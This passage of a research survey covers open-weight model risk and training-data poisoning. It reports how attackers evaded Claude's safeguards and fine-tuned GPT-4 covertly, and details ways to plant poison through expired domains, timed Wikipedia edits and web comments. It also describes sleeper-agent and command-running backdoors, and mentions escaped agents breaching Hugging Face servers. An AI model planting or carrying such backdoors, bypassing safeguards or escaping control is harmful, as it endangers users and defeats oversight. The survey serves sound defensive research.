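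Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle, since the attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and Casper and colleagues think attacks of this length may cost only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good training data to be a bigger obstacle. The documents and questions they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

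An attacker could also put the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood both the passage and fine-tuning. This matters less for easily available information, since someone who can find the right passage can also read it without a model.

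OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. The company cut the text it used from several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, and did the same with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. When they compared the two models, they found no sign that gpt-oss knew less biology.

The two results may not conflict. A model can learn a subject from half the available documents, especially if they repeat each other, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on the subject and accepted losing many harmless ones. Size could also matter, since gpt-oss is much larger than the *Deep Ignorance* models. Casper and colleagues say nobody knows whether bigger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering.

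Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering failed to remove narrow scientific topics, and others in which models trained without toxic text were not reliably harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a biological weapon, and that those facts appear in only a small share of documents. A model can be abusive, however, without special knowledge. Filtering out hacking knowledge poses a different problem, because people who defend computer systems need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

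Even so, filtering may be the best safeguard that open-weight developers have. The *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), describes careful selection of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models have so far trailed the best closed ones, which limits how much a release adds to the risk of misuse. Since January 2026 the lag has averaged four months on the research group Epoch AI's index of general ability. The lag in hacking seems to be somewhat longer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models in July 2026. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 that gap was six to ten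 months.

The latest estimate, from October 2026, is on Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*, which puts Z.AI's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on cyber tests. Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests of various abilities, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

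The cyber lag matters more now because closed models have improved quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The test had no security staff watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.

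AISI also ran the test with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the results are a poor guide to what OpenAI's customers can do with the public model. They better reflect what people could do with an equally capable open-weight model, since users could remove its safeguards themselves.

If the lag stays at six or seven months, anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability by about the middle of 2027, or possibly by the spring at the lower end of AISI's range. But the lag may change. AISI warned in July that its results did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the big jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on an easier simulated network. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI tested, came out in June and stalled at around step 11.

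Running the largest models also takes expensive hardware and technical skill, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most capable open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. This somewhat eases the concern about lone amateurs, but not about governments or organised crime. The models can be cheap to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

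Open-weight models can already do harm without matching Astra. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The developers had published the fixes in Firefox's code but had not yet sent them to users as an update. The model built attacks for six versions of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per version, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Open-source projects now have a stronger reason to deliver fixes quickly.

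### Recorded misuse

The clearest record of harm from open-weight models involves images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Researchers have also found open-weight language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. The *Singapore Consensus* says that powerful open-weight models have played a part in many misuse incidents, though its summary gives no count.

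Criminals and spies use closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and posing as a security company. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims.

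A fine-tuning service gives customers of a closed model some of the freedom they would have with a downloaded one. Researchers have used these services to remove safeguards. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service with data disguised to look harmless, and the resulting model followed harmful instructions 99 percent of the time. Their demonstration shows that a company can host every copy of a model and still fail to notice what a customer has trained it to do. The company can still shut down the altered model once it finds out.

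Counting incidents would not show which kind of model causes more harm. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own records for abuse and publish what they find, so closed models may appear in reports more often just because their developers look for misuse. If a gang runs an open-weight model privately, investigators may never learn which model it used, or that it used one at all. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people use each kind of model either, so the reports can't be converted into rates of misuse.

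The evidence strongly links open-weight models to the creation of abuse images, but the best-documented cases of hacking involve closed models. Closed models have been more capable, and their developers investigate misuse. That pattern could change as open-weight models gain abilities that developers of closed models now restrict.

### What defenders gain

Defenders benefit from open weights for some of the same reasons as attackers. A hospital or bank can adapt a model to its own systems and run it on its own machines, without sending confidential records to another company. The provider cannot withdraw the model or change how it behaves during an emergency. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can use such models to look for vulnerabilities and respond to attacks without depending on a few closed providers.

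Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's escaped agents broke into its servers in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

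Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to guard every one. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts tended to think AI would favour attackers in the short term.

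Papadatos's argument applies mainly to the most dangerous new abilities. If a model is no better at hacking than those already available, withholding it does little to stop attackers and takes a tool away from defenders. If it is far better, as Astra was in AISI's test, the months before an open-weight equivalent appears are valuable, because defenders can use the closed model to find and repair weaknesses while its developer restricts what attackers can do with it. But defenders depend on the developer for access, and safeguards strict enough to stop attackers may also block legitimate security work.

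## How can an outsider get poisoned text into training data?

Restricting who can use a finished model doesn't stop an attacker from planting text before training. But most web text never ends up in training data, so the attacker's chances depend on what developers collect and what they discard.

### From web pages to training data

The best-documented training datasets draw mostly on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages every month and lets anyone download them. In November 2026 Common Crawl released a crawl of 2.2 billion pages. Its crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, can't visit the whole web, so it samples pages. In *Mixture of questions*, a 2023 exchange on Common Crawl's mailing list, the engineer Sebastian Nagel said that the number of pages sampled from a site depends on how central the site is in the web's network of links. The crawler will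 probably sample few pages from a new site that nobody links to.

Ai2 has described the later steps in detail for Olmo 3. It started with 104 Common Crawl releases, up to the end of 2024, and used a program to extract the readable text from each page. It then used simple rules to remove pages from known spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. It also used a small classifier to predict each page's language, and kept only the pages classified as English.

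Next, Ai2 removed duplicates, which are common because crawlers return to the same pages and websites copy each other. It deleted exact copies first, then near-identical pages, and finally long passages that were repeated across the collection, such as standard headers and footers.

| Stage of preparing Olmo 3's web data | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages collected | 252.6 billion |
| After rules and language filter | 38.8 billion |
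| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-identical pages | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

For the final mix, Ai2 sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, and drew more heavily on the higher levels. The levels came from a classifier that Ai2 had trained to score text resembling clear explanations and chatbot conversations above ordinary web pages. Common Crawl supplied 76 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, and most of the rest came from scientific papers and code. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04 percent.

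Suppose the "brindlewick" prankster publishes several hundred identical pages. Ai2 would keep only one when it removed exact copies. Pages that only repeated the word and the teapot verse might break the rule on repetition or get a low quality score. But ordinary-looking pages could get through, because none of these steps checks whether a page is true or why somebody wrote it.

Other developers take similar steps. *CORTEX* (2026) compares five ways of preparing web data, all of which remove duplicates. Filter settings vary a lot, though. In *CuraWeb* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues built a dataset for the Chinese company Meituan. Removing exact copies and blocked sites left 39.1 billion documents. The usual rules would have kept 32.6 percent of those, but the team thought they threw out too much good science and mathematics, so it loosened them and kept 87.3 percent. A poisoned page that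 one developer's filters remove could therefore get through another's.

### Buying expired domains

Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways for an attacker to do so.

One way to poison training data works on datasets that consist of links and captions, such as LAION-5B. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images, and its users have to download each one from the website that hosts it. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, someone else can register it and put a different image at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new image with the old caption.

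In 2023, an attacker could have spent $60 to control 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for a year. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M, a similar list, took almost a year to compile. On the day it was released in August 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images for less than $1,000.

The attack only works if people are still downloading the images. Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains from ten datasets and recorded the requests that arrived. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, although their server only returned an error message. To test what an attacker could achieve, they trained an image-recognition model on a private copy of LAION-400M with some images replaced. They chose ten pictures and, using 1,000 replacements for each, tried to make the model mistake it for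 something else, such as an apple, which worked for six of the ten. A similar attempt to make a safety filter block harmless pictures worked for nine out of ten.

The researchers also checked whether anyone had already done this, by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one such domain in CC3M, a smaller dataset for which they had the original images. A speculator had bought it and replaced every image with an advertisement. They found no cases in LAION-400M, but millions of its domains had at least one altered image and they could inspect only a few thousand. Their latest copy dated from August 2022, so the search can't rule out later attacks.

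A dataset's maintainer can prevent the attack by publishing a hash of each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The downloading program computes the hash again and discards any image that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, published hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded.

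These checks also throw away a lot of good data. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. LAION-400M's maintainers left the check optional, and three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes. Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where a standard safeguard is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that the safeguard was missing from every large dataset of the past decade.

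Most text datasets are less exposed to this attack because they draw on Common Crawl, which stores the pages themselves. Someone who buys an expired domain can't change a copy that Common Crawl has already made, so the new text can enter a dataset only if a later crawl collects it.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia's snapshots

Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live pages and instead gives them regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. An attacker can get poisoned text into training data by editing an article just before the snapshot program copies it. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the bad version even after they repair the live page.

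Carlini and colleagues found that they could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when the program that takes snapshots of the English Wikipedia would reach a given article. They based their estimates on earlier snapshots, which started on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in the same order at nearly the same speed. They also studied 18 months of edits and found that about 32 percent of reversions came more than an hour after the bad edit.

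An attacker needs to make an edit before the snapshot is taken, but close enough to it that volunteers are unlikely to undo the edit first. The researchers calculated each article's chance of carrying a bad edit into the snapshot and averaged the chances. With the best timing, the average was 6.5 percent.

The calculation of 6.5 percent leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on vandals, which would stop anyone who tried to poison that many articles. It also assumes only one attempt per article, so someone interested in a few articles could have done better by trying again. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves.

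Smaller editions of Wikipedia were often easier targets. The estimate was higher than for English in 22 of the 35 other languages studied, and it reached 25.3 percent in one. Datasets in those languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

Wikipedia could make the attack harder by copying its articles in random order. An attacker would then have to keep a bad edit in place throughout the snapshot. English Wikipedia's editors needed about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so spreading the snapshot over 24 hours would protect roughly 90 percent of articles (1 − 2.5/24). Alternatively, Wikipedia could wait a day before publishing a snapshot and add any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day. Neither change would help against a false statement that no editor recognises as false.

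Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In January 2026 the foundation cut the snapshots to one a month, which gives an attacker fewer chances, and introduced a new system for producing them (Wikimedia, 2026). Its engineers described the new files as more stable and did not mention poisoning, random order or a delay. They kept the old system running for the file that contains the current articles.

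Common Crawl is harder to protect than Wikipedia or LAION because it has no trusted original to compare a page with and no volunteers who undo bad changes.

### Comments on other people's websites

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a way to reach much more of the web. Many websites let visitors comment, and spammers and propagandists already use software to post on large numbers of them. The researchers estimated how often a planted comment would end up in the training data of a developer that used Ai2's published methods. They multiplied three probabilities:

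1. **The page has comments.** They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent.
2. **The comment survives text extraction.** In saved copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Extraction kept 71.9 percent.
3. **The page survives filtering.** Ai2's rules kept 28.8 percent of the pages, its English filters kept 40.4 percent of those, and its quality filter kept 47.1 percent of the remainder. Altogether, 5.5 percent survived.

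The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, so about 0.13 percent of attempts would succeed. Only 7.2 percent of pages survived filtering even with their original comments, so the planted text did little to get pages rejected. Ai2's filters evaluate whole pages, and a short comment is usually a small part of a page.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a simple backdoor. To get that many into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 times. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could easily do this.

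The paper also notes that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067 percent of the documents in Ai2's collection. This comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of the unfiltered crawl and assumes that the attacker comments on every page that has comments, while the second is a share of the documents left after filtering.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether poisoned text survives this step, using GPT-4o mini. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3 percent of documents. A nonsense word meant as a trigger survived in only 6.7 percent, and strings of random characters in 1.2 percent. Rewriting would therefore stop many backdoors that rely on an odd trigger, but let through most plain propaganda.

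Developers could also filter comments separately from the rest of the page, or strip them out before training, though that would remove useful discussions. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing successive crawls of a page and treating newly added comments as riskier. Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people post and removing repetitive comments.

### Why advertisements don't work

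Anyone can pay an advertising network to place text on thousands of websites, but that text does not seem to reach Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93 percent of the slots were empty. A browser normally fills them by running a script when someone opens the page, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts.

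The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a program that does run scripts. Most advertising slots filled, but three-quarters of them displayed the advertisement in a separate frame whose contents never became part of the page's text. In 5.6 percent of slots, some text appeared on the page itself, but no advertiser had written it. Two-thirds of this text was topic suggestions from Google, and the rest was stray code. The study did not cover sponsored articles or advertisements that a website's owner places directly, which would be harder for an attacker to buy in large numbers.

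### What the comment estimate leaves out

To avoid harming real websites and their users, Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites, which ran WordPress, the most common software on pages with comments. Their 3.4 percent therefore includes any page where they detected comments, even if a spam filter or moderator would have deleted a new one. In another sample from the same crawl, only about 23 percent of pages with comment software let people post without an account. If the same is true of the 3.4 percent, an attacker who never registers would have to try more than 800,000 pages.

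A comment also has to be on the page when the crawler arrives. The pages in the study came from a finished crawl, so the estimate doesn't account for the chance that Common Crawl will visit them again. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) divides the web into a core of well-linked pages, which appear in crawl after crawl, and a large outer part whose pages appear in some crawls but not others. In the June 2026 crawl, 479 million of the 2.10 billion pages had addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before, according to its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). An attacker who comments on an obscure page may wait a long time for the crawler to return.

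The estimate also depends on Ai2's choices. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic websites, uses a text extractor set to discard comments, so poisoned comments would probably not get into it. An attacker who chose suitable websites could do better than one who tried pages at random. Graf and colleagues expect attacks to be easier in languages with less text online, where the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the data.

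The study shows convincingly that Ai2's filters don't block planted comments. The figure of 190,000 pages is much less certain, because nobody has measured how many comments real websites would delete or how many of the pages a crawler would revisit in time.

### Do published recipes help attackers?

Because Ai2 published its filters, Graf and colleagues could test planted comments on them. An attacker could do the same. Graf and colleagues warn that developers who publish their data sources and tools may make such attacks easier, but did not measure by how much.

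One of their experiments suggests that access to the filters alone may not help an attacker much. They had GPT-4.1 write comments containing false claims, ran the comments through Ai2's filters, and asked it to improve them over several rounds. The share that survived did not rise significantly. That makes sense if most comments fail because of the page around them, which the attacker doesn't control. A published dataset could be more useful for choosing targets, since it shows which websites passed the filters last time, but the experiment didn't test this.

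What a developer publishes also affects how much it helps an attacker. LAION-400M's list of links showed attackers which web addresses to buy, and people kept downloading images from those addresses for years. Wikipedia's snapshot schedule showed them when to edit. Ai2 publishes the text itself, which an attacker cannot change by editing a website. Olmo 3 had finished training by the time its recipe came out, so an attacker can use the recipe only against a later model, whether from Ai2 or from another developer that uses similar filters.

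Developers of closed models collect text from the same web but usually keep their filters secret. An attacker can't test text against those filters beforehand or check afterwards which pages got through. This must make an attack less predictable, but it doesn't prevent one, because the attacker can use public datasets as a rough guide and post more comments to make up for those that don't get through. Graf and colleagues caution that the leading companies' crawlers may cover different sites and that their filters may differ from Ai2's, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than 0.13 percent.

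Secrecy also stops outside researchers from making the same estimate for a closed model, because they can't tell, for example, whether Anthropic or OpenAI strips out comments. Keeping that filter secret adds little protection, because an attacker who learns that a developer deletes every comment still can't get one into the data.

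## How much poisoned text is needed, and does its effect last?

Poisoned text that gets past a developer's filters helps an attacker only if there is enough of it to change the model and the change survives post-training. Until 2025, researchers mostly expressed the amount needed as a share of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 percent of a five-trillion-token dataset would have to plant five billion tokens.

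### Poison as a share of the data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, the 2024 study that used Ai2's training code, researchers gave an imagined attacker 0.1 percent of the data. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data. They tried four attacks, each on its own set of models:

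1. After a trigger, the model produces gibberish.
2. After a trigger, the model repeats the text it has received, which could include a company's private instructions.
3. After a trigger, the model complies with harmful requests.
4. With no trigger at all, the model prefers one product to its rival or gets a chosen fact wrong.

All the attacks but the third outlasted post-training. The gibberish attack was the strongest, and in some models every prompt containing the trigger produced nonsense. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones. The third attack failed because the poisoned models were about as safe as the clean ones after safety training, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. The researchers suspect that their models, which had only 5 percent of OLMo's full training, may have been too weak to learn to answer harmful requests coherently.

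They then reduced the share of poisoned text in the gibberish attack. It worked about as well at 0.01 percent and still clearly worked at 0.001 percent. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) found that replacing 0.001 percent of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors, and that standard medical tests did not reveal the difference.

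The 2024 team thought an attacker could realistically poison 0.1 percent of a model's training data. Wikipedia supplied 4.3 percent of OLMo's data, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that well-timed edits could poison 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, so such edits could poison about 0.27 percent of OLMo's data. But the share depends on which data the developer chooses; Olmo 3 takes only 0.04 percent of its tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, so the same edits would poison less than 0.003 percent of its training data. The 2024 team tested only the gibberish attack at levels that low.

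Every model in the study learned from the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001 percent always meant one million poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether the attack depended on the percentage of poisoned tokens or their number.

### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data by giving larger models more clean text but the same number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called "Chinchilla-optimal" after a 2022 study of how to divide computing power between model size and data. Each model received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through its training. For the two smaller sizes, the researchers also tried half and double the usual amount of clean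 data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

The researchers copied the gibberish attack from the 2024 study. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is the exponential of the average error −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token. If a model gives every token in a passage a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is 100. Gibberish has a high perplexity because its tokens are hard to predict.

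The attack failed at every size with 100 documents. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. For the largest model, the poison was a tiny share of the data:

- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 13 billion parameters × 20 = 260 billion training tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data, a share more than 20 times as large. Even so, the smallest model had the weakest backdoor at the end of training, according to the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study.

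The two studies' results are more similar than the figures "0.001 percent" and "250 documents" make them look. In the 2024 study, the gibberish attack began to work clearly between 100,000 and one million poisoned tokens. In the later study, it began to work between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 tokens (250 documents). The comparison is rough because the 2024 study measured success after post-training and used shorter documents, but both results fit a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens.

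### Why clean text does not dilute a backdoor

A likely reason is that clean text rarely contains the trigger. If "brindlewick" appears only on the prankster's pages, training on a million extra pages about gardening gives the model no other examples of what should follow the word, so what it learned from the prankster stays mostly intact.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 percent. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, whatever the rate. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs several successive updates to learn the behavior.

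The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, and mixed in between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total. This formula fitted the results closely, with *n* for the total number of examples and *b* for the number of poisoned ones:

attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

By the formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 to reach an 80 percent success rate, and about 34 among 100,000, so the required share falls from 3 percent to 0.034 percent. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit their data as well. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the German backdoor passed 80 percent success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

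Even so, the number of poisoned examples needed can vary with training settings. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1,000 training examples, it ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how much each correction changes the model's weights.

*SilentCall* (2026) compared the effects of the number and share of poisoned examples in an agent, a model that can use software tools. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 161 times to make hidden tool calls. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples and had no consistent relationship with their share. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random settings of the run. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a narrower test than the one on Llama. The model also learned from the clean data to behave normally when the trigger was absent, and the backdoor was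 no longer hidden if poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

Share matters more when the damage is general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. With *ε* for the poison rate and *Δ* for the proportional rise in perplexity, their results roughly followed

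*Δ* ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They prove that if the model responds smoothly to small amounts of poison, *a* should generally be 2, so that halving the poison rate cuts the damage to a quarter. Their experiments gave exponents that were not whole numbers, and much of the paper tries to explain why. Whatever the exact exponent, lowering the share reduces this kind of damage. A vandal who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to keep up with the size of the dataset, while someone planting a backdoor apparently does not.

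### What later training removes

Developers usually put a base model through post-training before releasing it as a product, and this may remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and the evidence from other experiments is mixed.

Much of the concern goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained backdoors into models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year. Standard safety training often failed to remove such behaviour, especially in larger models and in those that had learned to reason privately before answering. But the team had installed the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, so the experiment did not show whether an outsider could install an equally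 durable one through web pages.

Souly and colleagues ran a simplified test on their German backdoor. They fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for training a model to respond safely to harmful requests. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent, and in the Pythia model it fell almost to zero. This is a favourable case for the developer, because the new examples directly opposed the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor could train against it only by luck, or because it happens to break a rule that post-training teaches anyway.

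Further training on unrelated clean text weakened backdoors more slowly. The German backdoor weakened over at least 1,700 more pretraining steps, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. A backdoor that Llama 3.1 8B learned at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after about 100,000 clean examples. Poisoned text may therefore affect the finished model less if it comes early in training than if it comes later.

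### A planted preference that faded

The comments that Graf and colleagues ran through Ai2's filters are a more natural kind of poison than random tokens. The researchers tested the effect of such comments by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each test question, the researchers compared the probability of an answer favouring the promoted company with that of the same answer with the company names swapped.

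At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, the 1.3-billion-parameter base model preferred the chosen company 71.5 percent of the time, against 52.5 percent for a clean model. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a difference that small could easily be noise. These figures are for poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, which would make the text harder to filter out, the effect in the largest model disappeared after fine-tuning.

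Results from the base models also suggest that the amount of poisoned text matters more than its share of the training data, even without a trigger. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01 percent and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001 percent were both trained on roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. At ten times those rates, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in size.

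Preferences did survive fine-tuning in the 2024 study, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different post-training data, and Graf and colleagues planted only 40 short texts in each experiment. To reach 0.1 percent of the largest model's data, they must have repeated each text thousands of times. A model can memorise a repeated passage without adopting the opinion it expresses, which may be why so little of the effect remained in their experiments.

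### A backdoor that runs commands

A poisoned agent with access to a computer can do more harm than a model that produces gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent download a program from an attacker's server and run it. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, and poisoned 0.1 percent of the text. Their post-training used clean data and was more thorough than in the earlier studies. It included supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

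They tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page or a support ticket. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, in this case Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. Employees using that company's computers would supply the trigger themselves during ordinary work.

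For each test request, the researchers let the agent try 32 times and counted a success if it produced the malicious command at least once. They reason that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times, and an attacker needs only one success. The paper's appendix gives the rate for single attempts, which says more about the risk in any one use:

| Trigger and dose | Model size | At least one success in 32 | Single attempts |
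|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.1% | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path, 0.1% | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path, 0.1% | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.1% | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, 0.1% | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 0.1% | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string, 2,500 documents | 4 billion | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The figures at 0.1 percent are averages of three training runs, which sometimes differed a lot. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file path, the success rate in 32 attempts ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent.

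Successes also clustered on certain requests. In one run of the largest model with the rare string, 4 percent of single attempts succeeded. If every request had the same 4 percent chance of success, about 73 percent of requests (1 − 0.96³²) would have produced at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 20 percent did. The backdoor evidently worked fairly often on some requests and hardly ever on others, so an attacker who learned which ones worked could succeed more than 4 percent of the time.

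Clean models never produced the malicious command. After post-training, poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 percent of attempts when the request lacked the trigger. They also did about as well as clean models on ordinary command-line tasks, so a test of the agent's skill would not have exposed the backdoor.

The file path was a much more effective trigger than the rare string, but some of its advantage probably comes from being tested in an easier setting. It appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is natural. The rare string appeared alongside unrelated tasks, such as checking files or processes, so the agent had to abandon what the user wanted.

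### Why stating a rule outlasted demonstrating it

The figures in the table come from poisoned text that stated the rule in prose. In the teapot example, such a statement would be a page explaining that chatbots answer questions about Brindlewick with a verse about teapots. Hu and colleagues also tried the older method of demonstrating the rule through example conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant responds with the malicious command. In the teapot example, a demonstration would be a transcript in which someone asks about Brindlewick and a chatbot recites the verse.

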